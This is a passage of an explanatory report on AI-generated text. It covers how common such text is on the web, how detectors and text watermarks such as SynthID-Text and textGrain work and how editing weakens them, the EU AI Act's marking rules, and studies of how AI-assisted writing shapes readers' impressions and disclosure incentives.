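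The researchers ran Open Pangram on every page and Binoculars on pages containing English. To correct for errors, they treated flags on pages from before 2022 as mostly false positives and estimated the false-positive rate separately by language, length, domain type and tier. They measured sensitivity on collections of known AI text. For Open Pangram, they left out a collection that overlapped with the detector's training data. Including it would have raised the measured sensitivity on fully AI-written English text from 73% to 90% and lowered the estimated prevalence by about a fifth.

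They combined all this in a Bayesian model. It evaluates many combinations of error rates and prevalence, rather than putting one fixed value for each error rate into the correction formula, and gives more weight to combinations that fit both the test results and the flags. The final range therefore includes uncertainty about the detectors. The model also allows the error rates to shift once after 2021, since both the web and the language models have changed.

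The estimated prevalence for August 2026 is 23.6%, with a range of 22.9% to 24.4%. Prevalence rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

The share of AI text varied widely by language and domain type. In August 2026 the estimate was 32.8% for pages only in English, 20.2% for pages with English and another language, and 17.0% for pages without English. It was 29.5% for .com, 14.6% for .org, 6.1% for .edu (mostly American universities) and 5.8% for .gov (American government bodies). Differences in language, length and tier explain part of the gap between domain types, but after adjustment the estimate was still 26.4% for .com and 7.5% for .gov.

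Prevalence was 11.6% in the top tier, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% in the lowest. The two lowest tiers are mostly small businesses, local organizations and personal sites, such as a Louisville dog-walking service and a Swedish rabbit breeder. These two tiers contain about 70% of the pages and account for 79% of the increase since the end of 2021.

The range of 22.9% to 24.4% is too narrow, because it assumes that the model is right. Reasonable variations gave 22.3% to 24.2%, and removing the shift in error rates gave 27.7%, though that version fitted the data much worse. In a small trial, the researchers let the false-positive rate drift gradually instead of shifting once, and the final estimate ranged from 9% to 22%. Nobody has a set of recent web pages known to be written by humans, so if a detector flags more pages in 2026, the cause could be more AI text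 or more false positives.

The second detector, Binoculars, does little to settle this. It flagged only 8% to 13% of the recent English pages that Open Pangram flagged, as one might expect if many came from models it can't recognize. The estimate therefore rests mostly on one detector. The rise itself has some support, though. Bestvater and colleagues also ran about 62,000 pages through Pangram's paid version 3.3, which flagged very few pages from before ChatGPT, and found a similar increase. Both Pangram detectors come from the same company, so this isn't a fully independent check.

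### Why other counts differ

Visokay and colleagues summarize two more counts. Graphite, a marketing firm, studied English-language articles on the web. Russell and colleagues (2026), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, examined 186,000 articles from 1,500 newspapers and found AI use mostly at small local ones.

| Study | What it counts | Latest data | AI share |
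|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Web pages in all languages | August 2026 | 23.6% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English web pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages new to the Internet Archive | May 2025 | about 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles | Early 2026 | nearly half |
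| He and Govindan | New English sites that are mostly AI text | July 2026 | 20.9% |
| Russell and colleagues | American newspaper articles | Summer 2025 | about 9% |

Much of the difference between estimates comes from whether a study counts all pages or only new ones. Bestvater and colleagues found 10% for all pages and 35% for new ones in the same snapshot, because the web contains many pages from before ChatGPT. The 35% is less certain, because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date and those pages may not be typical.

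Estimates of growth can differ for the same reason. Graphite found that the AI share of new articles stayed about level from early 2025 to early 2026, while Visokay and colleagues found faster growth across all pages. These findings can both be true because if half of new pages are AI text each year, the AI share of all pages keeps rising toward half. It also rises faster than it did when the AI share of new pages was still climbing from zero.

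The hardest gap to explain is between Bestvater and colleagues' 10% for English pages and Visokay and colleagues' estimate of 32.8% for pages only in English, because both studies used Common Crawl and Open Pangram. Bestvater and colleagues didn't correct for errors. With a false-positive rate of 1%, which is about what they saw before ChatGPT, and a sensitivity of 72%, the formula raises their figure to roughly 12.7%. The correction is only rough because the two studies used different thresholds. Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with little text. They estimate that without this filter, their detector would flag 13% to 19% of all English pages, which is closer to 10% but still higher. Neither study explains the remaining difference.

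The estimated share of AI text also depends on how pages are weighted. Dolezal and colleagues took one page per site, so a dog-walking service counted as much as a national newspaper. Because AI text is more common on small sites, this gives a higher estimate than counting every page equally.

The studies also use different definitions of AI text. Dolezal and colleagues include pages that a model only helped with. He and Govindan count a site only if models wrote most of its text, and they try to exclude human text that a model polished. Their estimate depends on the Binoculars detector. It fell from 25.0% for sites from the first half of 2025 to 20.9% for early 2026. They suspect that the detector was missing text from newer models and treat their figures as lower bounds.

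Errors matter less when the share of AI text is high. The detector in Graphite's 2025 study wrongly flagged 4.2% of older articles and missed 0.6% of those that Graphite had generated with GPT-4o, according to the news report *The web is still mostly written by humans, study finds*. Correcting for these rates would change a flagged share of 50% to 48%. The detector probably misses more than 0.6% of AI articles on the web, though, since people use many other models and often edit the results.

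### Readers and quality

These percentages don't measure how much AI text people read. One site may publish thousands of pages that hardly anyone opens. He and Govindan found 18 sites that shared an advertising account and had over 290,000 posts in total. Each site credited all its articles to a single invented author. Visokay and colleagues report that the top tier holds about 4% of pages but 30% of PageRank, which approximates the time that someone following links at random would spend there. Such a person would encounter less AI text than a count of pages suggests.

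However, most people don't follow links at random, and search engines also lead them to small sites. The researchers He and Govindan sent 10,000 how-to questions to Bing in 2025. For 44% of them, at least one of the top ten results led to a site that was mostly AI text. Bing ranked such sites only slightly lower than others, with a median rank of 12 compared with 11. The study didn't measure how often people clicked on them. Common Crawl also misses pages behind a login and much of social media, so estimates based on it leave out a great deal of what people read online.

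The prevalence of AI text doesn't show whether that text is worse. Dolezal and colleagues tested this by having 50 people check factual claims extracted from web pages against reliable sources. The share of false claims did not rise significantly in months with more AI text. But each person checked claims from only five pages, for a total of at most 250 pages over nearly three years, or about eight a month, so the test could easily have missed a moderate rise in errors. It also compared months rather than AI and human pages on the same subject, so it can't show whether a person would have made fewer errors on a particular page.

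## Watermarks placed in text as it is generated

Detectors such as Pangram and Binoculars rely on patterns that models happen to produce, and those patterns change with each new model. A watermark is a pattern that the provider adds on purpose, using a secret key. The provider has to add it before the user receives the answer, so text generated before the provider introduced watermarking will never have one.

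### The green-list scheme

Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed one of the first watermarks for language models in 2023. At each step, their scheme uses the key and the preceding text to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The split looks random to anyone without the key, but the same key and preceding text always produce the same split. The program then raises the model's scores for the green tokens by a fixed amount before it draws the next token. Red tokens remain possible, but green ones appear more often than they otherwise would.

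To check a text, a detector needs the key but not the conversation. It rebuilds the two lists at each position and counts the green tokens. If the green list holds a share γ of the vocabulary, a writer who doesn't know the key will use about γT green tokens in a text of T tokens. If the text actually contains g of them, the test is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The top of the fraction is the surplus of green tokens over the number expected by chance. The bottom is the standard deviation, which measures how much the count typically varies by chance. Suppose each list holds half the vocabulary and 130 of a text's 200 tokens are green. About 100 would be expected by chance, with a standard deviation of 7.1, so z is 30/7.1, or 4.2. Fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts of this length would score that high.

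A watermark's false-positive rate can mostly be calculated, because the key's lists are unrelated to anyone's writing style. This is an advantage over detectors without a key, whose false-positive rates researchers have to measure on similar human texts. Repetition complicates the calculation, because if a text contains the same phrase ten times, a naive count includes any chance matches in that phrase ten times.

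Longer texts give stronger evidence. If 65% of the tokens are green, z is 2.1 after 50 tokens, 4.2 after 200 and 8.5 after 800.

Boosting green tokens can introduce errors where the model has little choice. In the landlord's letter, after "I am writing to", the model gave "let" a probability of 30% and "confirm" 10%. If those two are green and the boost triples the weight of green tokens, their combined probability rises from 40% to 67%. Later, the model gave "year" a probability of 97%. If "year" is red and its three alternatives are green, the chance of a green token rises only from 3% to about 8%. That adds little evidence but nearly triples the risk of a wrong word, and in computer code a single wrong token can break a program. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) cites a study in which such a watermark made programs fail their tests more often, and marking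 only the high-entropy tokens largely solved the problem.

### Choosing between ordinary draws

SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, can leave the model's probabilities unchanged and use the key only in the random draw of each token. In the simplest version, the program draws two candidates for the next token, each exactly as an unmarked model would. It then uses the key and the preceding tokens to give each candidate a score of 0 or 1. It keeps the candidate with the higher score, or picks one at random if they tie.

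After "I am writing to", the candidates might be "inform" with a score of 0 and "notify" with a score of 1, so the letter continues with "notify". After other words, the scores could be reversed. No word scores higher in general, so "inform" still comes out 40% of the time when averaged over many possible keys. The full version is a tournament with more candidates, in which the winners compete in further rounds with new scores. The detector recalculates the scores of the tokens in a text and takes their mean. In the simple version, the mean is about 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

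How much more depends on how often the two candidates differ. If the program draws the same token twice, the key has nothing to decide, and the winner's score is 1 half the time. If the candidates differ, the winner scores 1 unless both have a 0, which means three-quarters of the time. With C as the chance of drawing the same token twice,

expected score = 1/2 + (1 − C)/4

In the landlord's letter, C was 0.30 after "I am writing to" and 0.94 before "year", so the expected scores are 0.675 and 0.515. Two hundred tokens like the first would contain about 135 ones instead of the 100 expected by chance, for a z of about 5. The same number of tokens like the second would contain about 103, which could easily happen by chance. Text of the second kind would have to be about 140 times as long to provide equally strong evidence.

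Code and fixed facts mostly resemble the second kind. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "2 + 2 =", after which the model has no real alternative to "4". Light proofreading is similar, because a model that corrects only spelling and commas has to reproduce nearly all of the user's words, so almost every token is close to certain. If the model makes free choices at only 12 places in a 300-token email, the simple watermark raises the expected number of ones from 150 to about 152, while chance typically moves the count by nine. If the model writes the whole email freely, the watermark adds about 52 ones.

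Methods that leave the probabilities unchanged don't make a single answer worse, but they can make answers more alike. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked on watermarks at OpenAI, proposed an early method in which the same key and the same preceding text always lead to the same next token. With a fixed key, two landlords who typed the same request could get identical letters, so a long match between the letters would no longer suggest that one landlord had copied from the other.

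OpenAI's watermark, textGrain, limits this loss with an "entropy budget", the share of the model's randomness in word choice that the key may remove on average. 机器之心's *给ChatGPT打水印的人，是「统计学诺奖」得主苏炜杰* (2026) reproduces an example from OpenAI's technical report. After "The morning was", the model assigns a probability of 30% to "warm", 25% to "cold" and the rest to four other words. The program uses the key to sort the words into pairs, such as "cold" with "sunny", and shift the pairs' probabilities. The pair with "cold" rises from 35% to 69%, which raises "cold" from 25% to 49%. Other keys would lower its probability, and the average across keys stays at 25%. A larger budget makes the watermark easier to detect but also makes repeated answers more alike.

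### The European law and the rollout

Google has watermarked text in Gemini's consumer products since 2024, with little public attention. OpenAI had also built a text watermark by then but withheld it, partly because even a low error rate would produce many false flags at ChatGPT's scale. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way and make them detectable, as far as technically feasible. The requirement doesn't cover AI systems that help with standard editing and don't substantially change the user's material.

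The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on June 10, 2026, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the law. About 190 organizations signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026) explain in *Watermarking* that signatories must put an imperceptible watermark in free-form text of more than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. An image file can carry a signed label as well, but text loses its label when somebody copies it out of the file. Companies that don't sign have to explain and document for themselves how they comply.

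An amendment gave systems that were on the market before August 2 until December 2, 2026 to comply. The main deployments differ in where they apply:

| Product | Which text | Start | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Consumer products | 2024 | SynthID-Text |
| Claude | All supported models, worldwide | Models launched since August 2, 2026, with older ones added later | A version of SynthID-Text |
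| ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool | Eligible users in the EU | Rollout announced on October 5, 2026 | textGrain |
| OpenAI models inside other companies' software | Selected models, worldwide, if the company opts in | October 5, 2026 | textGrain |

Anthropic applied its watermark worldwide because it had no durable way to limit the mark to one region. By early December, it had also extended marking to older models, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. For six of those models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control randomness. OpenAI started regionally so that it could learn from real use first. The American landlord's letter would therefore carry a mark if Claude had written it, but probably not if ChatGPT had. Mistral, a French AI developer, published its own watermark on December 2, the day the transition period ended.

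### Who can check a text

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers a public detector that the tenant who receives the letter could use. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*, reports that OpenAI decides case by case which researchers and expert organizations may use its detector. Anthropic announced in August that a detection service would come soon, but in early December it was still in a private preview for groups such as regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and schools. Some companies can also use it to check their own Claude output.

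The Code of Practice allows such limits while detection of free-form text remains unreliable, provided that experts with a legitimate need get useful access. OpenAI says it keeps the tool off the public web because of the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. Public access would also let people keep editing a text until the detector no longer found the watermark. But without public access, most recipients get no direct benefit from a law meant to make AI text identifiable. On the day the transition ended, Aaronson told EUobserver that he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*).

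Even an approved fact-checker has to ask each provider separately, because every company uses its own keys. If Anthropic finds no watermark in a text, ChatGPT may still have written it. Under the Code, signatories must make their watermark detection interoperable by February 2, 2027, which could let someone check a text for several providers' watermarks at once.

### How often detectors find the mark

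Users can't switch off Claude's watermark, and by September 2026 no provider had released matching answers with and without its watermark. Nemecek and colleagues therefore tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two small open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model answered 500 open-ended prompts with and without the watermark, starting from the same random seed. The researchers also generated a second answer without the watermark from a different seed, to see how much the text varies by chance.

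The watermark changed the quality of prose no more than a new random seed did. Another language model compared marked and unmarked answers and chose the marked ones 50.1% of the time for Gemma and 51.5% for Llama, with ties included. When set to flag 1% of unmarked texts, the detector found 39% of marked passages at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400. For these models, the detector would therefore miss most texts that are just long enough to need a watermark under the Code.

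The watermark was much harder to detect in code. The models wrote ten solutions to each of 364 programming problems, and the detector's scores separated marked from unmarked programs only slightly better than chance. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical with and without the watermark, because the key never changed a token. Many programs were also short. On Gemma, 61.8% of programs passed their tests with the watermark and 61.4% without it. On Llama, 60.7% passed with it and 63.8% without it, a larger difference than chance would explain.

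OpenAI's figures for textGrain are higher. On text about psychology, its detector found about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages at the same 1% false-positive rate (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). Detection was substantially lower in mathematics. The difference from the 39% may come from the method, the strength of the watermark, the models or the texts. Nemecek and colleagues also used a simple detector that averages the scores, while the public SynthID-Text software includes a trained one. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* compares several methods at a similar loss of variety, on 256-token outputs and with a false-positive rate of only 0.1%. Mistral's own method found 91% to 95% of marked texts, more than SynthID-Text or textGrain. Mistral ran that comparison itself, and OpenAI ran the tests in which textGrain matched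 or beat its rivals.

### What editing does to the mark

Each token's score depends on the tokens before it, usually four of them in SynthID-Text. Changing one word therefore spoils that word's score and the next four. If an editor replaces a share d of the tokens at random, the share of scores that remain intact is

(1 − d)⁵

Replacing 10% of the tokens leaves 59% of the scores intact, and replacing 25% leaves only 24%. The detector cannot distinguish intact scores from damaged ones, so the damaged ones dilute the average. Restoring the original strength of evidence takes about three times as much text when 10% of the tokens are replaced, and 18 times as much when 25% are.

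Rijo reports a similarly steep decline in OpenAI's tests, where detection of textGrain drops to 17% after 25% of the words change. Real edits often come in clusters, which damage the watermark less than the same number of changes scattered through the text. A landlord who cuts one paragraph and adds a line about a gate leaves most of the remaining scores intact, although the shorter text contains less evidence. Paraphrasing or translating the whole letter removes much or all of the signal.

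Delbianco and colleagues simulated a one-round version of the tournament to see how this affects individual decisions. They let the detector return "inconclusive" and limited wrong attributions to about 1%. With 10% of the tokens replaced, it confirmed the mark in 24% of marked texts that were 200 tokens long and 90% of those that were 3,200 tokens long. A watermark with more rounds should be confirmed more often, but short messages and reviews would still be the hardest to judge.

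In the same simulation, Delbianco and colleagues set the detector's limits on unedited text so that it would wrongly rule out the watermark in only 10% of marked texts. When they then replaced 15% of the tokens, it ruled out the watermark in 80% to nearly 100% of them. A provider that tests its detector only on fresh output could therefore badly overstate how much a negative result means for a forwarded email that has been edited.

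### What a mark shows about a forwarded text

A detected watermark is evidence that a particular provider's model produced some of the wording. In the landlord's case, it could show the tenant that Claude was probably involved, but not whether the landlord asked Claude for the letter or copied someone else's template. The relative with forty units would send out letters with the same watermark without using Claude. A tenant who quoted most of the letter in a complaint would also reproduce the watermark.

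The mark also doesn't show where the thirty-day deadline came from. It could be equally strong whether the landlord typed the deadline into the request or let the model invent it. In a translation, the model chooses every word even though all the ideas come from a person. Anthropic acknowledges that its watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. Since about two-thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT ask for changes to an existing text, many marked documents will have started as a person's draft.

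The neighbor's summary, "you get thirty days to object", is too short to carry a detectable watermark, so the wrong deadline can spread well beyond the text a watermark could trace. A missing watermark is also weak evidence that a person wrote something, because the text might have come from a model that doesn't add watermarks or been heavily edited.

### Disputes over quality, privacy and false attribution

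Anthropic's announcement in August 2026 angered some users, who canceled their subscriptions. A program advertised as removing the watermark collected more than ten thousand endorsements on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. Nemecek and colleagues point out that some critics called the watermark useless because it was easy to remove, while others called it inescapable. Tests of similar watermarks support neither claim, since the marks largely survive light edits but not a thorough rewrite.

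Critics also said that the watermark would make Claude's writing and code worse. Anthropic replied that its internal tests had found no effect on content, creativity or readability. It also cited Google's comparison of nearly 20 million Gemini responses, in which users rated marked and unmarked answers about equally. Google ran that comparison itself and released only overall results. The independent test on open models supports the companies' claims about prose but leaves a small doubt about code. Its results may not apply to Claude, because Anthropic hasn't disclosed how strongly it applies the watermark or whether it switches it off where entropy is low.

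Anthropic says the watermark contains nothing about the user, the organization or the conversation, and the published SynthID-Text method doesn't encode such information either. However, a provider could give each customer a different key and then check whose key matched a text, and no outside test could reveal this. Only an independent audit of the keys could confirm Anthropic's assurance, and no accredited body exists to do one. A provider that stores conversations could also search them for a sentence, whether or not it was watermarked, so the privacy of the logs matters at least as much.

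False attribution worries people who use a chatbot only to polish their work. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that a press release written by a person could carry an AI watermark if a press officer has Claude tidy it up. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, objects that marking proofread text goes beyond the law, which exempts proofreading, while a publisher can release a fully AI-written article without a visible label. Anthropic answers that a few corrections usually leave too little signal to detect. That follows from the entropy calculation if the model changes only a few words. But Abdulhai and colleagues found that models changed essays more than students did, even when the models were told to make minimal edits, so asking for light proofreading doesn't guarantee a faint watermark.

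A detector can also flag text that no watermarked model helped write. As with ordinary detectors, such errors matter most when watermarked text is rare. Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance*, give an example in which 0.1% of documents carry a watermark. If a detector finds 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, only 47.4% of the documents it flags are watermarked.

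Watermark detectors may be less likely than ordinary detectors to wrongly flag non-native English writers, because a plain style doesn't reproduce the pattern set by a secret key. But anyone who disputes a result currently has to rely on a detector that the provider built, calibrated and controls. Nemecek and colleagues therefore want providers to release matched outputs with and without the watermark, report detection scores rather than just verdicts, and publish their settings. They also call for independent audits and a common test procedure. Outsiders could check the deployed system directly in only one case, and there Anthropic's claim that it adds no hidden characters or extra tokens held up.

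### Using watermarks to measure spread

Word statistics and ordinary detectors may mistake human writing for AI text if people start using the words that chatbots overuse. Watermarks could help surveys of AI text avoid this problem, because people can't pick up a secret key by reading marked text. Researchers also wouldn't need old human writing as a baseline, since they could calculate the expected score of unmarked text from chance alone.

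As with word frequencies, a survey could use texts that are too short to judge one by one. Suppose marked tokens score 0.6 on average and unmarked ones 0.5. A marked letter of 100 tokens would typically give a z-score of only 2. If 5% of 10,000 letters of that length carried the mark, the overall mean would be 0.505. That surplus of 0.005 would be clear, because it is ten times the amount by which chance would typically move the mean.

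Estimating the share of marked letters from the surplus requires knowing how much editing has weakened the mark. If editing has reduced the average of the marked letters to 0.55, the same surplus means that 10% of the letters carry the mark, not 5%. A survey that assumes unedited text would therefore give a minimum share. Weijie Su, a statistician who helped design textGrain, and his collaborators have studied how to estimate the marked share of mixed text. Stock phrases that appear in many letters would need special care because they repeat the same scores.

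Liang and colleagues, Holzwarth and colleagues, and Visokay and colleagues estimated how common chatbot text is from word frequencies or from detectors that don't use a watermark key. The web pages Visokay and colleagues studied run only to August 2026, when Claude's watermark had just appeared and ChatGPT's had not. Approved researchers can now ask OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their watermark detectors, but each detector would count only that provider's marked text. The detectors would miss most ChatGPT text from outside the EU and text from open models whose operators leave the watermark out. They may also pick up some signal from other models, because a model trained on marked text can inherit traces of the watermark.

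Watermarked pages could still help researchers test ordinary detectors. Studies of the web mostly measure sensitivity, the share of AI text a detector catches, on texts the researchers generated themselves, which may differ from what people publish. Researchers could instead run a detector such as Pangram or Binoculars on recent pages with a strong watermark to estimate the detector's sensitivity in real use. The estimate would probably be too high, because heavily edited pages lose their watermarks and would be left out. Researchers also couldn't measure the false-positive rate this way, because a page without a watermark may still be AI text.

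## Emails, applications and opinion pieces: what readers infer

Most people who receive a letter can't check it for a watermark, but they form an opinion of whoever signed it. A tenant who gets a fluent, firm letter about a rent increase may conclude that her landlord is educated, knows the law and won't back down, and she may decide not to object. If a chatbot wrote the letter, her conclusion may be wrong even when every date and amount is right.

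Economists study such conclusions with signaling theory, which Michael Spence set out in 1973. An action is good evidence of a hidden quality if it takes time or effort, especially for people who lack that quality. A careful job application may take an hour, which someone who doesn't understand the job or doesn't much want it will seldom spend. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, give the example of a handwritten apology, which is more convincing than a text message because it takes more effort and is harder to fake. A chatbot can produce a careful text in seconds. Readers who don't suspect its use will keep drawing the old conclusions, but others may stop giving anyone credit for writing well.

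### How AI changes the impression a writer makes

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with British adults. In all, 2,939 people wrote political opinions with and without AI, and 11,091 others rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI might be involved.

In the main study, 1,501 writers each responded to three political propositions, such as making COVID-19 vaccination mandatory. For each, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then generated a paragraph from the rating, the list or the writer's own paragraph. The writers edited the AI version until it reflected their opinion, then chose which version they would rather use to explain their view to someone.

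Participants edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and most of those edits were small. They preferred the AI version in 63% of cases and their own in about 16%. Convenience can't explain much of this preference, because they had already written their own paragraph. In just over half the cases where they preferred the AI version, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own writing did.

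Readers then rated the paragraphs and their writers on 29 attributes. The main comparison left out cases where the writer preferred their own paragraph, since they would probably not have sent the AI version. All 29 ratings shifted by more than chance would explain, and the three models shifted them in similar ways.

| What readers judged | Change with AI |
|---|---|
| How informative the text was | +23.4 points out of 100 |
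| The writer's optimism | +9.6 |
| Clarity | +9.5 |
| The writer's confidence | +7.8 |
| How extreme the opinion was | +4.5 |
| The writer's friendliness | +4.5 |
| Anger | −3.7 |
| Disgust | −3.5 |
| Higher education | odds 5.3 times as high |
| Higher income | odds 4.4 times as high |
| Native speaker of English | odds 4.1 times as high |

If half of readers would place a writer's education above a certain level after reading the human paragraph, about 84% would do so after reading the AI version.

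The effect was largest for weaker writing. People whose own paragraphs sounded unusually hesitant gained about 18 points in perceived confidence, while those who already sounded very confident gained fewer than 3. The effect was also larger when the model had less human input. Across the 20 attributes with a 100-point scale, the average shift was 10.5 points when the model had only the agreement rating, 6.0 when it improved the writer's paragraph and 4.8 when it rewrote the paragraph. Most writing requests are for revisions, so the lower figures are probably closer to ordinary use.

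Röttger and colleagues compared readers' ratings with writers' own answers to the same questions and found that AI made the readers less accurate. AI may still correct the impression left when a confident person writes a hesitant paragraph, and many writers did say that the AI version fitted their opinion better. But they were more willing to seem clearer than to seem more politically extreme, with average acceptance of 81 and 35 respectively on a scale from 0 to 100.

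### Warnings, instructions and reranking

Röttger and colleagues next tested whether writers would act differently if they knew about these effects. They warned some of 669 new writers, for example, that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. Writers saw the warning before editing and again before choosing a version. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited the AI text or preferred it. The researchers conclude that ignorance of the effects is unlikely to explain the preference for AI text. However, a general warning doesn't show writers how readers would see the paragraph in front of them.

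The researchers tried to make the models' paragraphs less extreme in a study with another 769 writers. These models worked from lists of reasons, and without any intervention their paragraphs seemed 7.4 points more extreme than the writers' own. With an added instruction to preserve the writer's position, the gap was 6.2 points, but the drop could be due to chance.

A method called reranking worked better, cutting the extra extremity to 3.4 points. The researchers used the earlier ratings to train two models. One predicted how strongly, on a 100-point scale, readers would think a paragraph's writer agreed with the proposition. The other predicted the score for the paragraph that the writer would have produced from the list. The chatbot then wrote ten versions, and the program chose the one whose predicted score was closest to the one predicted for the writer's own paragraph.

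Reranking also made the AI text less popular with writers, who preferred it to their own in 49% of cases, compared with 59% without reranking. Writers liked that the AI text made them seem more confident, but readers tend to see confident writers as more extreme, so choosing a more moderate paragraph removed about 27% of the gain in perceived confidence. A company that trains its models to please users would therefore have little commercial reason to adopt the method.

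### Trust and persuasion

Two further studies, with new readers, tested whether these impressions affect what people do and think. In the first, 802 readers received 20 pence per round and could send any part of it to a paragraph's author. They understood that the amount would triple and that the author could return some of it. Readers sent an average of 1.56 pence more when the paragraph was AI-assisted. In the second study, 7,996 readers gave their opinion on a proposition before and after reading a paragraph about it. On a 100-point scale, AI-assisted paragraphs moved them 1.41 points further toward the paragraph's position than human ones did.

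Both effects depended on how much AI had changed the impression a writer made. The advantage in trust rose from 0.58 pence where the impression had changed little to 2.49 pence where it had changed a lot, and the advantage in persuasion rose from about zero to 2.87 points. Röttger and colleagues take this as evidence that the changed impressions drive the effects. But AI changes weak paragraphs most, so the pairs with large changes probably include many poor human paragraphs. AI may therefore do little to make someone who already writes well more trusted or persuasive.

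A shift of 1.41 points is also small for a single reader, though it could matter more on a social network where many people edit their posts this way. The participants had little at stake, and people may edit more carefully when writing under their own name to an employer or a friend.

### Why senders don't disclose AI use

Röttger's readers didn't know that AI might be involved. Zhu and Molnar tested whether people suspect AI use without being prompted. In November 2024, they showed 647 American adults an email from someone called Alex. It was a thank-you message from a close friend, a nanny's job application, a data analyst's cover letter or a colleague's feedback on a project. ChatGPT had written all four, but the researchers told participants different things about its role. Participants rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, intelligence and diligence. The ratings are in units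 of roughly one standard deviation, with zero as the average.

| What participants heard about the email's origin | Impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.43 |
| Alex wrote every word | +0.39 |
| Alex or a chatbot could have written it | +0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote all of it | −0.94 |

Participants who heard nothing about the origin judged Alex as favorably as those who believed Alex had written every word. Those who knew the writer could be either Alex or a chatbot were only a little more critical. If their impression was a weighted average of the human and chatbot ratings, they put the chance of a chatbot at about 19%. Zhu and Molnar contrast this with the 46% of participants who had used a chatbot for a message in the previous two weeks. But someone who did so once or twice may have written most of their messages unaided, so 19% may not be far off for a single message. It is more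 surprising that people who heard nothing about the origin showed no suspicion.

A second experiment seven months later, with 654 people, used a social media post, texts apologizing for a canceled dinner and a dating profile. The results were the same, according to *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026). Participants who knew about the AI thought the sender had made less effort and the text reflected the sender's feelings less well. Together, these two judgments accounted for the whole penalty. People who often used AI themselves were no more suspicious than others, though Molnar reports in The Conversation that they penalized disclosed use slightly less.

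Both experiments used imaginary situations and messages that a chatbot had supposedly written in full. *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox* (Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, 2026) included partial use. Its 547 participants rated the writer of a work email or social media post in favor of remote work. For the email, trust averaged 5.5 out of 7 when the writer had worked alone and 5.4 when AI had helped, a difference that could be due to chance. It fell to 4.1 when AI had written everything. On social media, even partial help lowered trust, from 5.6 to 4.8.

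The same participants rated the importance of disclosing AI use at 5.4 out of 7. On average, they didn't expect a disclosure to make them think worse of a text, but those who read about a fully AI-written text clearly trusted its author less. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) suggests that such penalties arise partly because readers treat a message with an AI label as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character.

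Senders have a strong incentive not to disclose that a chatbot wrote their message. In Zhu and Molnar's first experiment, disclosure would lower the recipient's impression of the sender from 0.43 to −0.94. More suspicion wouldn't remove the incentive. If recipients assumed a 50% chance that a chatbot had written any undisclosed message, the weighted average impression would be about −0.28, well above −0.94. People who had written their own messages would make the same impression, and would have no easy way to prove that they hadn't used a chatbot.

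Some senders edit chatbot text to make it look human. *The Fabricated Front* (2026) quotes a worker who removes unnatural words from AI-written reports and may "even add in a grammatical error" so that the reports seem human to colleagues.

### Work passed on to colleagues

A sender can also save time by leaving the checking or thinking to the recipient. The coaching company BetterUp and the Stanford Social Media Lab call the result "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks substance. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* reports that 40% of the 1,150 American desk workers they surveyed in September 2025 said they had received workslop in the past month. Each incident took about two hours on average to deal with. *These 2 kinds of employees are emerging in the AI-generated ‘workslop’ era* (Coacci, 2025) reports that about half thought less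 of the colleagues who sent it.

BetterUp, which sells services meant to help companies use AI better, estimated the cost of workslop at $186 per employee per month, or $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. The two figures are consistent only if the $186 applies to the 40% of employees who received workslop, which would make the average over all employees about $75 a month.

Collins (2025), in *Is there an AI workslop problem?*, notes that the survey covered only poor work that respondents believed came from AI, not good AI work or the bad reports that the same colleagues would have written without AI. Collins also describes the two hours as each respondent's total time on workslop for the month, not the time per incident. Later surveys by the same partners, which also depend on respondents' judgment and memory, included nearly 2,300 workers in three countries by March 2026. BetterUp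 reports that 44% of Canadian desk workers had received workslop.

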